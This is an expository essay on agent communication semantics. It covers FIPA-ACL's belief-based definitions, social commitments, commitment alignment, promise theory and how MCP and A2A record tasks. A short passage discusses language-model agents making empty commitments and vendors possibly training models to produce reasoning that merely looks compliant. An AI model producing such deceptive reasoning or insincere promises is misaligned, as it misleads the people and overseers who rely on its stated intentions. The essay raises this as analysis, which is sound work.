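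To request a report, Ana must believe that Ben is the one who would send it, and must not believe that he already intends to. The term FP(a)[i\j] adds any conditions that the action places on Ana's own state of mind. She wants the report to be sent, but she cannot assume that it will be. In FIPA's example, Harry wants to hold a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining, but he can't count on an answer because she may be busy.

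Even this careful standard defines "request" in two ways. The library of acts requires only that the sender not believe the receiver already intends the action, while the annex on the logic requires the sender to believe that the receiver does not already have the action as a goal. If Ana has no idea what Ben is planning, she may send him a request under the library's definition but not under the annex's.

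### What Ben's "agree" means

Suppose Ana and Ben are both agents that use FIPA-ACL. On Monday they exchange these messages:

| Field | Ana's message | Ben's message |
|---|---|---|
| act | request | agree |
| sender, receiver | ana, ben | ben, ana |
| content | (action ben (send-report ana thursday)) | the same action, with the condition "true" |
| language | fipa-sl | fipa-sl |
| protocol | fipa-request | fipa-request |
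| tag | reply-with: report-1 | in-reply-to: report-1 |

The condition in Ben's message lets him qualify his agreement, and "true" means that he has no qualifications.

FIPA defines "agree" as a kind of "inform". When Ben agrees to send Ana the report by Thursday, he is informing her that he intends to do so. He must believe that he has this intention, and he must not believe that Ana already has a view about it. He wants her to believe that he intends to send it.

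In Owens's terms, Ben has stated an intention but not made a promise. FIPA kept the intention to act from Searle's conditions for a sincere promise but left out the obligation. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, observes that neither KQML nor FIPA-ACL provides commissives. This fits the formal definition of FIPA's "agree" act, despite the act's name.

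FIPA's account of intention resembles Cohen and Levesque's, but it doesn't let an agent drop a goal just because the reason for it has gone. Read literally, this means Ben should carry on even if a colleague writes on Wednesday that nobody needs the report any more, because he can still produce it. If Ana sends "cancel", she tells Ben only that she no longer intends him to send the report, which FIPA points out is not a request to stop. The colleague can't properly cancel Ana's request, because "cancel" concerns the sender's own intention. This happens to match the rule that a bystander has no standing to release Ben.

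None of this determines whether Ben owes Ana the report. Under FIPA's separate request protocol, an agent that agrees then reports success or failure, so an observer could notice if Ben fell silent. But the definition of "agree" specifies no consequence if he fails to deliver.

FIPA's English descriptions sometimes specify more than its logical formulas. In the English description of "request-when", a request to act once some condition holds, the receiving agent should either refuse or take on a "commitment" that lasts until the agent discharges it, the requester cancels it or the agent can no longer honour it. The formula contains just the requester's statement of what it intends the other agent to do. Only a developer who implemented the English description would build something close to a record of obligations.

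### The verification objection

Munindar Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, presses an objection that he had also made in 1998:

1. Programs by different makers need a standard that somebody can test. Otherwise, when an exchange goes wrong, nobody can tell which program broke the rules.
2. FIPA's rules are about what the sender believes and intends.
3. Nobody can establish from outside what an arbitrary program believes or intends.
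4. So nobody can test whether a program follows FIPA's rules.

The third step combines two difficulties. A vendor may keep its code secret, and even somebody who has the code may not know which parts of it count as an intention. FIPA allowed an agent's goals and intentions to be explicit entries in a data structure or merely implicit in the "call stack and programming assumptions" of a simple program. If they are implicit, a developer can claim that the program has almost any intention, and it is hard to see what would prove the claim wrong.

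FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved conformance testing and left the problem for later work. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) credits FIPA-ACL with verifiable communication, but this is true only of a message's form, not its meaning. A program can easily check that an "agree" message has the right fields.

Ben's behaviour does provide some evidence of his intentions. If he agrees to forty requests and starts none of them, Ana can reasonably doubt that he intended to. But a single missed report could result from an insincere "agree", an honest change of plan or a broken server, and only the insincere "agree" would have broken FIPA's rule for that act. The rule is therefore least useful in the ordinary case, where Ana has one missing report and wants to know whether Ben did anything wrong.

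FIPA also assumed that agents are sincere. In a footnote, it says that an agent might sometimes prefer to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, but it puts such cases outside the standard's scope. The assumption suits a cooperative team better than a market. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis criticise FIPA for this assumption, since agents also communicate when they compete and deceive.

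The rule against telling people what they already know causes trouble even among honest agents. People often close a negotiation by repeating its result, as in "So that's Thursday, then." Ben is not allowed to send this as an "inform" if he believes Ana already knows it.

Developers who needed such a message had to stretch an existing act or invent a private one, which brought back the drift that FIPA had wanted to prevent. FIPA itself stretched "cancel" by recommending it for ending a subscription, while noting that the formal definition might not properly capture that use.

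### Definitions that somebody could check

Several researchers looked for definitions that avoided the problem. Pitt and Mamdani (1999), in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, defined acts by their place in a protocol and used mental attitudes only to link what an agent thinks of a message's content to how it responds. A request, for example, might be a message to which the receiver may reply "agree", "refuse" or "not-understood". An observer can check this from the messages alone. This approach resembles the conversation for action and also doesn't settle what Ben owes once he has agreed.

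Wooldridge kept a mental term, "know", but one with a precise meaning for programs. In his language, a program knows a fact if the fact is true in every state of the whole system that the program cannot distinguish from the current one. Someone who has the code can in principle prove that a program knows what it tells others. The language also includes "commit", which an agent uses to guarantee that it will perform an action before some condition becomes true.

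This solves the attribution problem but not the access problem, because the proof requires the code. It also sets a very strict condition for commitments. If the accounts system might go down on Wednesday, Ben doesn't know that he will send the report by Thursday, so he may not commit to it. People make promises despite such risks, and those promises are useful partly because they settle who must deal with the consequences. Wooldridge offered the language only as a proof of concept. In a later article, *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages* (Wooldridge, 2000), he considered what it would take for an independent observer to determine whether an agent conforms.

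### In defence of beliefs and intentions

FIPA's definitions make more sense as a guide to choosing messages than as a test of compliance. An agent that wants Ana to believe something can look for an act whose rational effect is that belief, then check the act's preconditions. A list of who owes what to whom would not help it decide what to say.

The definitions also distinguish lies from mistakes. Suppose Ben writes that the report is in Ana's folder when it isn't. His message would look the same whether he lied or had checked the wrong folder, but anyone deciding whether to trust him again, or trying to repair him, needs to know which happened.

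Beliefs and intentions are also much easier to check when one designer builds the whole system. FIPA-ACL drew heavily on ARCOL, a language France Télécom developed for its own dialogue system, ARTIMIS. According to the company's *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, ARTIMIS had a "rational unit" at its core, so developers could add a service without specifying how it related to all the others. Someone who builds every agent in a system knows how each one stores its beliefs and can compare the code with the definitions. Singh's third step therefore fails in that setting, but it holds when Ana's and Ben's employers buy their agents from different vendors, the situation a public standard is meant for.

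Mentalist definitions can also refer to the mental states of more than one agent. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, Smith and Cohen redefined requests as steps towards a joint intention, the shared state of mind that some theorists think underlies teamwork. Unlike FIPA's "agree", this definition includes Ana's state of mind as well as Ben's, though an outsider would still find it hard to check whether they share an intention.

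### Do language models change the objection?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If Ben's reasoning contains "I'll say Thursday to end the conversation", a reader has better evidence of insincerity than anyone testing an agent in 1998 was likely to have.

Recent work nevertheless repeats the old objection. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) says mentalist definitions are unsuited to independently built agents whose internal representations are hidden, and *CoordX Types* (2026) points out that one agent cannot check another's mental state. Access remains a problem because the company that runs Ben may be able to read his reasoning, but Ana usually can't.

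The text also may not report what drives the action. *CBCL* (2026), which proposes a formal language for agents, cites work showing that many different internal states of a model can produce the same words, so a reader can't recover the state from the text. The text could still be useful, just as a thermometer is useful even though many kinds of weather produce the same reading. Ana needs to know only whether Ben will work on the report, but she would need some reason to think that his reasoning reliably indicates this.

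FIPA's logic avoids this difficulty by assuming that agents are never wrong about their own attitudes, so an agent that believes it intends to send a report does intend to send it. But a language model can make an empty commitment with no sign of deceit. For its goal to persist as FIPA's logic requires, something outside the model, such as a scheduled task, would have to run the model again. An operator can inspect the task, and it is probably better evidence than the model's reasoning.

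Reasoning text therefore helps an operator investigate its own agent, but it is a poor basis for a standard between unrelated operators. If vendors had to prove compliance by showing their models' reasoning, they would also have a motive to train the models to produce reasoning that looked compliant.

### What FIPA achieved, and why adoption stalled

FIPA-ACL did reach working software through toolkits such as JADE, the Java Agent Development Framework, as Milkowski and Weninger note. FIPA also standardised common sequences of messages. One is the contract net, a procedure for allocating work by inviting bids, which agents can follow without any theory of belief. In FIPA's example, one agent calls for proposals to sell 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10, and another proposes 5. The buyer then accepts or rejects the proposal, and a seller whose bid succeeds does the work and reports the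 result.

FIPA-ACL became a recognised standard in academic research, according to *Coral Protocol* (2025), but neither it nor KQML spread widely among language-model agents. By 2011 Chopra and colleagues, nine researchers in the field, described the impact of the field's advances as "somewhat muted". They agreed that FIPA's semantics did not suit open settings, where independently built agents meet, and that the meaning of messages in such settings should be defined using social ideas such as commitments between agents. Several of the nine had developed such alternatives themselves, so their agreement is not very surprising.

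Some of the causes were technical. Besides the problem of testing, agents needed a common vocabulary. FIPA's messages had a field for naming one, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that this identified the problem without solving it. Two agents could both write "send-report" when one meant a draft and the other meant audited figures. FIPA offered services for negotiating such differences, yet *G2CP* (2026) reports that interoperability was often difficult in practical deployments. *CoordX Types* adds that neither the KQML paper nor FIPA's specification of message structure defined how to authenticate a message, so Ana could not use the language alone to verify that an "agree" came from Ben. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained in 1999 that arguments about semantics had crowded out practical issues like these.

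The commercial causes are harder to establish. FIPA's members were free to ignore its specifications, and an agent that claimed to comply had to implement only one of the 22 acts, "not-understood". FIPA also warned that using its technologies might infringe patents, and urged developers to check before implementing them. Such warnings are common in standards, but they give a small company one more reason to hesitate. Demand may have mattered more. A company whose agents communicate only with each other gains little from a public language, and Wooldridge thought that the lack of interoperability was perhaps the biggest obstacle to wider industrial use of agents. If he was right, that lack left companies with few outside agents to communicate with, and so with little reason to pay for a public language.

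## Social commitments: obligations recorded between agents

When Ben sends Ana FIPA's "agree" message, he tells her what he intends but takes on no obligation to her. Munindar Singh and several other researchers proposed instead to define a message by the obligations it creates or changes, an approach they called social semantics. Ana can then keep a record of who owes what to whom without knowing what Ben intends, using only the messages and a rule they both accept about how each message changes that record.

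### The parts of a commitment

The record consists of entries of the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). Each entry means that if the antecedent comes true, the debtor owes it to the creditor to make the consequent true. Suppose Ben can't write the financial report without the approved budget, and on Monday he tells Ana, "If you send me the budget by Tuesday, I'll send you the report by Thursday." His promise becomes

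C(Ben, Ana, budget by Tuesday, report by Thursday).

If he promises the report unconditionally, the antecedent is just "true".

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, also gave each commitment a "context group", such as a company or an online marketplace. The group's rules apply to both parties, and it settles their disputes. Later papers mostly left the group out for simplicity. In his contribution to the survey by Chopra and colleagues, Singh argued for bringing it back.

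A debtor can owe something without intending to deliver it. Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline owes every passenger a seat, but it can't have the goal of boarding all 120. It expects at least 20 of them not to turn up, and compensates anyone it leaves behind. A record of commitments can list all 120 obligations, which would be hard to account for if commitments were defined by the debtor's intentions.

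### From creation to breach

Singh's 1999 paper lists six operations on a commitment: create, discharge, cancel, release, delegate and assign. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, add the states a commitment reaches as its conditions come true or fail.

| Event | Who brings it about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create | the debtor | The commitment begins. |
| Detach | whoever makes the antecedent true | The debtor now owes the consequent unconditionally. |
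| Discharge | normally the debtor, by making the consequent true | The commitment ends in success. |
| Cancel | the debtor | The commitment ends because the debtor withdrew. |
| Release | the creditor or the context group | The commitment ends, and counts as neither success nor failure. |
| Delegate | usually the debtor | Somebody else becomes the debtor. |
| Assign | the creditor or the context group | Somebody else becomes the creditor. |
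| Violate | nobody in particular | The antecedent came true, but the consequent no longer can. |
| Expire | nobody in particular | Neither the antecedent nor the consequent can come true any more. |

Ben's promise could turn out in several ways:

| Day | Ben keeps it | Ben breaks it | Ana releases him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ben creates the conditional commitment. | The same | The same |
| Tuesday | Ana sends the budget, which leaves C(Ben, Ana, true, report by Thursday). | The same | The same |
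| Wednesday | Ben works on the report. | Ben does nothing. | Ana writes, "I don't need it after all." The commitment ends. |
| Thursday | Ben sends the report and so discharges the commitment. | Midnight passes without a report, which violates the commitment. | Ben owes nothing. |

If Ana never sends the budget and Ben never sends a report, the commitment expires and nobody has done anything wrong. If a colleague writes on Wednesday that nobody needs the report any more, the entry does not change, because the colleague is not the creditor. Under the rule that Wei and colleagues tested in 2026, a deputy named by Ana could release Ben. In this scheme, Ana would first have to assign the commitment to the deputy, or the context group would have to release Ben.

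Researchers disagree about who may cancel a commitment. Singh would let a debtor cancel at will, because nobody can force an independent agent to act, and leave the context group to decide on the consequences. A marketplace might excuse a merchant who cancels and refunds the customer after a tsunami has destroyed the factory, but penalise one who cancels because the price has gone up. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) lets only the creditor cancel, which amounts to release. This rule is closer to Owens's view that a promiser can't free himself. Singh's rule has the practical advantage that Ben can announce on Wednesday that he is dropping out, and the record will show it. Cancelling wouldn't make him compliant, though, because Singh requires a compliant debtor to discharge every detached commitment.

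Delegation can also weaken Ana's position. Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, define delegation as ending Ben's commitment and creating a new one with another agent, Carla, as debtor. The definition does not require Ana's consent, so the new debtor may be someone she would never have relied on for the report. A careful designer would probably keep Ben liable until Carla delivers.

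Singh also disagrees with Cristiano Castelfranchi, who helped establish the idea of social commitments, about whether the creditor has to accept a commitment before it exists. Castelfranchi thinks acceptance is required, partly because a debtor could otherwise "commit" to harming somebody. Singh replies that a shop's offer stands while the customer silently thinks it over, and that a creditor who doesn't want what the debtor has promised can ignore it or release the debtor. The two rules have much the same effect if Ana reads her messages, but under Singh's she has to notice an unwanted promise before she can get rid of it.

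### What a message does to the record

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh used commitments to define the kinds of message that FIPA had defined in terms of beliefs and intentions. He borrowed from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that a speaker makes several claims at once, and that a listener can challenge each one. If Ben promises to send the report, he commits himself to the claims that he will send it, that he intends to send it, and that he is in a position to keep such a promise.

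Intention therefore still matters, as something Ben has publicly vouched for. Ana may never be able to prove him insincere, though she could catch him if he told Carla the opposite an hour later. The claim about his ability is more useful for software agents. If an agent says "I'll check again tomorrow" but has no way to do so, that claim is false as soon as it sends the message, and somebody who can inspect its tools could find this out immediately instead of waiting for the deadline.

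Requests fit this scheme less well. In his table, Singh defines Ana's request in terms of a commitment from Ben to her, which suggests that asking is enough to commit him. In the text, Singh explains that Ben normally has to accept first.

Fornara and Colombetti solved this with a "precommitment", an entry that names Ben as the possible debtor but does not yet bind him. Ana's request creates it. Ben can turn it into a commitment by accepting or delete it by refusing, and if he does neither, it lapses after a set time. If he sends the report without first promising to, the entry goes straight from precommitment to "fulfilled".

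Fornara and Colombetti, however, define informing and promising identically. "The figures will arrive on Tuesday" and "I'll send the figures on Tuesday" both commit the speaker to the figures' arriving, so a wrong forecast looks just like a broken promise. They acknowledge that they left this distinction out. In his later essay, Singh separates "practical" commitments to bring something about from "dialectical" commitments to stand by a claim, which at least makes it possible to record forecasts and promises separately.

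Singh also came to doubt that any short list of message types could suit everyone. A price quote on a stock exchange gives the price of the last trade, whereas a quote from a shop is an offer to sell. An airline's quote may be valid for a minute and a supplier's for thirty days. He therefore recommends that each industry or community define its own messages by their effects on commitments. For a simple sale, Chopra and Singh define "offer" as creating a commitment from merchant to customer, "accept" as creating one from customer to merchant, and "reject" as releasing the merchant from its commitment.

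### Buying software through NetBill

Yolum and Singh worked this approach out for NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods over the Internet. In the original version, the customer asks for a quote, the merchant gives one, the customer accepts, and the merchant delivers the goods in encrypted form. The customer then sends an electronic payment order. Once a payment server has moved the money, the customer gets a receipt containing the key that unlocks the goods. Yolum and Singh left out the banking steps and defined the rest with three conditional commitments:

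| Commitment | Meaning | Messages that create it |
|---|---|---|
| C(merchant, customer, acceptance, goods) | The merchant will send the goods if the customer agrees to pay for them. | the quote |
| C(merchant, customer, payment, receipt) | The merchant will send a receipt if the customer pays. | the quote, or the goods themselves |
| C(customer, merchant, goods, payment) | The customer will pay if the goods arrive. | the acceptance |

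In an ordinary sale, the merchant's quote is a commitment to deliver the goods if the customer accepts. The customer's acceptance is also a commitment, and it meets the merchant's condition, so the merchant now owes the goods. Delivering them fulfills that obligation and leaves the customer owing the payment. When the customer pays, the merchant owes a receipt, and once the merchant has sent it, neither owes the other anything.

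Now suppose that the merchant sends the goods before the customer has accepted anything, or even asked for a quote:

1. The merchant sends the goods. This creates C(merchant, customer, payment, receipt). The customer has promised nothing and owes nothing.
2. The customer likes the goods and sends a payment order. This makes the antecedent true, so the merchant now owes the receipt unconditionally.
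3. The merchant sends the receipt and discharges the commitment.

Yolum and Singh count a protocol run as complete when no unconditional commitment remains open. This run is complete, even though it skipped the request, the quote and the acceptance.

By the same test, the run would also have been complete if the customer had kept the goods and never paid. The merchant would have had no grounds for complaint, because the customer had not agreed to buy anything. Sending goods first carries little risk if they are encrypted, since they are useless without the key, but a merchant who sends a working trial version relies on the customer's honesty, as many software companies do.

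### Why this is less brittle than a fixed sequence

A conventional protocol lists the permitted sequences of messages. If every sequence must begin with a request for a quote, a merchant who advertises by sending an unsolicited quote breaks the protocol, even though this harms nobody. The designer can add a path for that merchant, and another for a customer in a hurry who accepts without asking the price, but Chopra and Singh object that this makes the agents harder to build and still leaves an arbitrary selection of paths. With commitments, the designer defines the effect of each message once, and an agent can work out which sequences leave nobody in default on a commitment.

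Yolum and Singh demonstrated this with a planning program that searched for ways the parties could reach a state in which the merchant had delivered some software and the customer owed the price. It found the usual route of quote, acceptance and delivery, and a shorter one that began with the acceptance.

The definitions can still forbid a harmless order of events, just as a list of sequences can, if the designer builds a required order into them. In Yolum and Singh's rules, a payment order counts as payment only if the goods have already arrived, so a customer who paid in advance would not be recorded as having paid.

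An agent must also be able to reason about commitments, unless someone compiles them into an ordinary list of states beforehand. In the survey by Chopra and colleagues, Frank Dignum warns that the extra computation isn't worthwhile for every application. Jamal Bentahar points out in the same survey that an agent can settle all its commitments while breaking a rule it never committed to. For example, a merchant might deliver on time by using a courier that the marketplace has banned. A fixed sequence is probably better for a process with a few steps that never change, such as resetting a password.

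### When messages cross

So far Ana and Ben have shared one record. If they work for different companies, each will probably keep a separate copy and update it as messages arrive. Suppose Ana sends the budget on Tuesday morning, and in the same minute Ben writes, "Sorry, I have to withdraw that offer." Their copies now disagree, even though both people have applied the rules correctly. Ana's copy shows that she met the condition before she heard of any withdrawal, so Ben owes her the report, while Ben's shows that he withdrew before he heard about the budget, so he owes her nothing.

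Chopra and Singh (2009) analyse several such cases in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*. In one, a bookseller called Bookie offers a customer called Alice a book for $12, gets no reply, and repeats the offer while her refusal is on its way. The last message Alice sees is therefore an offer, while the last one Bookie sees is a refusal. Chopra and Singh call two agents "aligned" if, whenever the creditor's record contains a commitment, the debtor's does too. If only the debtor has a record of the commitment, the agents still count as aligned, since nobody is expecting anything from the debtor.

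One remedy would be to make each agent wait for an acknowledgement before its messages take effect. Chopra and Singh reject this because Ben would then need Ana's approval even to cancel. They propose these rules instead:

- Repeating an offer has no effect if the same offer, or a better one, has already stood. Bookie's second message therefore doesn't revive what Alice refused. If he wants to try again, he has to give the deal a new identifying number or improve it.
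- A refusal that arrives before the offer it answers counts as if the offer had already been made and refused.
- The creditor tells the debtor when the condition has come true, and the debtor tells the creditor when the job is finished.
- The parties settle in advance whether a cancellation or a fulfilled condition wins when the two cross.

Chopra and Singh prove that agents who follow their rules stay aligned, as long as one compares the agents' records only when neither has a notification left to send. The last rule settles the budget case. If a fulfilled condition takes priority over a cancellation, Ben has to reinstate his promise as soon as the budget arrives; if the cancellation takes priority, Ana has to release him. The mathematics works either way, so the choice depends on who should bear the risk. The rules also don't help if Ana and Ben mean different things by "report".

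### Information protocols

Singh, Chopra and Samuel Christie have since tackled the problem at the level of the messages themselves. In an "information protocol", each message has some items that the sender must already know and some that the sender supplies by sending it. No rule specifies the order directly. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, their 2025 description of the software they have built for this, uses a simple purchase:

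| Message | What the sender must already know | What the sender supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Request, from buyer to seller | nothing | an order number and an item |
| Shipment, from seller to buyer | the order number and the item | the delivery status |
| Payment, from buyer to seller | the order number and the item | the amount paid |

The buyer can pay before or after the goods arrive, and the two messages can cross without causing problems. If the payment arrives before the request, the seller can still ship, because the payment message contains the order number and the item. Duplicate messages are harmless because they add no information. Two agents may know different things at a given moment, but in a well-designed protocol they can't hold contradictory values for the same piece of information.

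A program called Tango checks this before anyone builds an agent. It found twelve complete orders in which the parties could send and receive these messages, reduced them to one representative case, and confirmed that the purchase can always finish and that no piece of information can get two values. Each check took about a thousandth of a second. The researchers then altered the protocol so that the shipment and payment messages both set the amount paid, and Tango reported the conflict.

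The same check could catch the dispute over the budget at the design stage, while it is still easy to fix. If Ana's budget and Ben's withdrawal each supplied a value for "outcome of the offer", Tango should flag the design as unsafe. The designer would have to decide beforehand whose decision stands, for example by turning Ben's withdrawal into a request that Ana release him.

Information protocols do not record who owes what, so the researchers add commitments on top. *Tosca* (2017) combined information protocols, a commitment language called Cupid, and the work on alignment. Cupid turns each commitment into a query on a database of messages, so an agent can look up which of its promises are still open. A newer tool, Azorus, lets programmers write agents that act on the results of these queries. The toolsuite paper calls Tango stable, Cupid a beta version and Azorus an alpha version, so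 the tools for tracking obligations are the least mature.

Lost messages remain a problem, because a seller who has shipped the goods and received no money can't tell whether the payment was lost or the buyer never sent it. Mandrake, another of the tools, lets the seller's agent send up to five daily reminders, stopping when the payment arrives. Ana could send Ben reminders in the same way.

The toolsuite paper also criticises current language-model agent frameworks for often arranging agents in a fixed graph of tasks. It describes this as a return to rigid workflows whose drawbacks researchers have known for decades. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on small worked examples, and the paper doesn't compare its own approach with a fixed task graph on the same job.

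### Deciding whether the consequent came true

All of these methods assume that somebody can tell whether Ben has sent "the report". Fornara and Colombetti assign this to a "notifier", which marks each condition true or false and can't change its verdict afterwards. They don't explain how the notifier determines this. For a payment, the notifier could be a bank's computer. For the report, a mail server could confirm that Ben sent a file by Thursday, but not that the file was any good. If Ana finds on Monday that the totals are wrong, the notifier can no longer change its verdict.

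Singh replies that people have to say what they are committing to. He distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor. Likewise, Ben can promise to send a report or to send one that Ana accepts. If he promises the latter, Ana decides whether he has kept his promise, as in the conversation for action, but she could reject good work. The context group would then have to act as what Singh calls a court of appeals, which in practice means that a person has to read the report.

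Vague promises cause a related difficulty because Fornara and Colombetti's scheme requires a condition to have a time interval, and either to hold throughout it or to come true at some point within it. "I'll send the report soon" has no end date, so Ben could never break it. "I'll let you know if anything changes" has the same problem, and it also doesn't specify what counts as a change. Almost ten years later, in the survey by Chopra and colleagues, Fornara and Colombetti wrote that there was still little work on formalising what messages are about, and that repeated actions and group agreements remained open problems.

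Adding detail to a commitment doesn't always help. In Singh's example of a merchant who sells cello strings, a customer can easily check a commitment to supply a particular make of D string, but would have to inspect the stockroom to check a commitment to supply the oldest one in stock. Singh recommends leaving such internal matters out. That is good advice for avoiding excess detail, but Ana still has to decide what to do with "soon". She could ask Ben for a date. If he won't give one, the record should probably keep his own words and mark the deadline as unknown, because if the software made up a date, it would be recording a promise he didn't make.

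### A breach without consequences

Suppose everyone agrees that Ben owed Ana the report by Thursday and didn't send it. The record now marks the commitment as "violated", and nothing else happens. Dignum therefore objects that defining messages by commitments moves the problem without solving it, because the definitions don't connect a commitment with what the agent will do. Amit Chopra replies that the definitions aren't meant to do this, because Ben's designer decides how Ben behaves, and that a group must be able to identify broken promises before it can punish them.

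Both are right about this, but Dignum's point matters more to Ana, who wanted a report rather than a finding. Fornara and Colombetti suggest that an institution could impose sanctions or publicize an agent's reputation. Chopra and Singh show how to write a remedy as a further commitment, C(merchant, customer, violation of the first commitment, discount on the next purchase). The merchant can break this commitment too, and Chopra and Singh acknowledge that the customer may then have to turn to authorities such as the courts. The chain has to end with a party that can act against the debtor without the debtor's cooperation. A marketplace can do this by suspending a seller's account, which works if the seller can't open another.

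### Promise theory

Promise theory, a separate line of work, does without obligations altogether. Mark Burgess, who created the CFEngine software for configuring large numbers of computers, proposed it in the mid-2000s and developed it with the computer scientist Jan Bergstra. Its central rule is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. A server can promise to supply data and a client can promise to use it, but neither can promise what the other will do.

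Researchers on commitments largely agree that an agent should not create a commitment with another agent as debtor, the party that must fulfil it. Chopra and Singh list doing so as a design mistake. In their example, a shop called EBook offers Alice a book that a different company, BookWorld, would have to deliver. EBook may do this only if BookWorld has already agreed to accept such orders.

The two approaches differ over what a promise does. For Burgess and Bergstra, a promise announces an intention but doesn't by itself create an obligation. Each agent judges for itself whether the promiser has kept it. Ana may conclude that Ben broke his promise while Ben concludes that he kept it, and the theory doesn't require their judgments to agree. This avoids the problem of alignment and the need for a notifier. But there is no obligation for Ana to release Ben from, and no shared finding that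 she can show anyone else.

Treating a promise as an announcement of intentions may suit a network of computers, where an administrator mainly wants to know what each machine will try to do and can replace any that fail. But if Ana has turned away the consultants because Ben said he would write the report, an announcement of his intentions gives her little to rely on. She would be better off with a commitment that only she can release him from.

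## MCP, A2A and payment mandates: what current agent protocols record

Developers now connect language-model agents mainly through two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. Both can track a piece of work as a "task", but neither has a field for a promise. A third standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), records what a person has authorised an agent to buy.

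### MCP: calling a tool

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. A program called a server offers tools, such as a database search, and the client, which is the software around an agent, calls them. The MCP project names its versions by date. It released the current one on 28 July 2026 and plans the next for March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The July version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions. Servers used to give each client an identifier and keep track of the connection. Now each request contains everything the server needs to handle it. If an application needs to remember something between calls, a tool can issue an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back later. Its maintainers report that this often works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and use it with other tools.

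Some calls take too long to answer at once. An optional extension, which Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes, allows the server to reply with a task that the client can check on. The task's status is working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. Suppose Ana calls a reporting tool on Monday and gets a task back. She could easily misread three parts of it:

- "Completed" includes calls that returned an error. If the tool answers that it can't reach the accounts system, the task is complete. "Failed" is for errors in the protocol's own messaging.
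- Each task has a "time to live", which looks like a deadline but only determines how long the server must keep the task. The server can change it, and once it runs out, may mark the task as failed and delete it.
- If Ana cancels, the server has to acknowledge her message but doesn't have to stop work.

The server also can't give Ana a list of her open tasks. The maintainers removed that function because, without sessions, a server can't safely determine which tasks to show to whom. So Ana has to store each task's identifier herself.

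These choices are sensible for a tool such as a database search, which doesn't need to make promises, but less suitable when the "tool" is another agent. If Ben is behind an MCP server and ends a reply with "I'll let you know if anything changes", he can keep that promise through MCP only if Ana's client has subscribed to his updates.

### A2A: delegating a task

Google published A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) took over the project that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the specification reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and that the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, also under the Linux Foundation, that August.

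A2A is designed for agents that can't see each other's plans, memory or tools. An agent publishes a "card" listing its skills, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes as things the agent is likely to succeed at. The card is therefore a forecast of what the agent can do rather than an offer to do it.

Suppose Ana and Ben are agents that belong to different companies, and Ana sends Ben a message asking for the financial report by Thursday. Ben can answer with another message or create a task. If he just writes back "I'll send it by Thursday", there is no task, so A2A has nothing to track. If he creates one, it might look like this on Monday afternoon:

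| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task identifier | task-418, which Ben's software generated |
| Context identifier | board-papers, which groups related tasks and messages |
| State | working |
| Status message | "I'll send it by Thursday." |
| Timestamp | Monday, 14:05 |
| History | Ana's message: "Please send me the financial report by Thursday." |
| Artifacts (the outputs) | none yet |
| Metadata | empty |

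The deadline appears twice, both times in ordinary prose. A2A has no deadline field and no label for the kind of speech act. A message's "role" shows only whether it came from the client or the agent. A developer could put a date in the metadata, but another company's agent wouldn't be built to look for it there.

The prose may also be lost. The agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and messages from before the task existed may be missing. The specification warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information. Yet the A2A Protocol documentation describes agents that first negotiate the scope of a job in messages and then create a task to track it. If Ana and Ben agree that the main tables are due by Thursday and the text later, the task might not include that agreement. Each could save a copy, but they would then be relying on two private records.

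### Does "working" mean that Ben has promised?

A task in A2A has one of nine states. The table compares these states with the events in the life of a social commitment in which Ben is the debtor and Ana is the creditor.

| State | Meaning in A2A | Nearest event in a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | The state is unknown. | None |
| Submitted | Ben has acknowledged the task. | None, because Ben may still refuse |
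| Working | Ben is processing the task. | Perhaps creation |
| Input required | Ben needs more information from Ana. | Perhaps a condition that Ana has yet to meet |
| Authentication required | Ben needs a credential or an approval. | The same |
| Completed | The task finished successfully. | Discharge, according to Ben |
| Failed | The task finished with an error. | Possibly violation |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion. | Cancellation by Ben or release by Ana |
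| Rejected | Ben decided not to do the task. | Refusal, or cancellation if he had already promised |

One can reasonably argue that "working" amounts to a promise. Ben could have rejected the task, but he started it, and Ana can see that he did. Dietz would probably call this a tacit promise, like that of the baker who takes an order without speaking.

But "working" describes what Ben is doing now, and he may still reject the task later if he can't or won't go on. His software may also set the status before he has considered the request. In the sample code that Ghumare reproduces, the program sends the "working" status before it passes the client's message to the agent. The status is therefore weak evidence that Ben has accepted the task. If his own words accompany it, as in the example above, they are much better evidence.

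The "rejected" state covers two moves that The Coordinator kept separate. If Ben rejects the task on Monday, he has declined a request and owes nothing. If he rejects it on Wednesday, after telling Ana she would have the report, he has withdrawn from a promise. Both cases end in the same state, so a company that compared agents by their rejection rates would treat an honest refusal like a broken promise.

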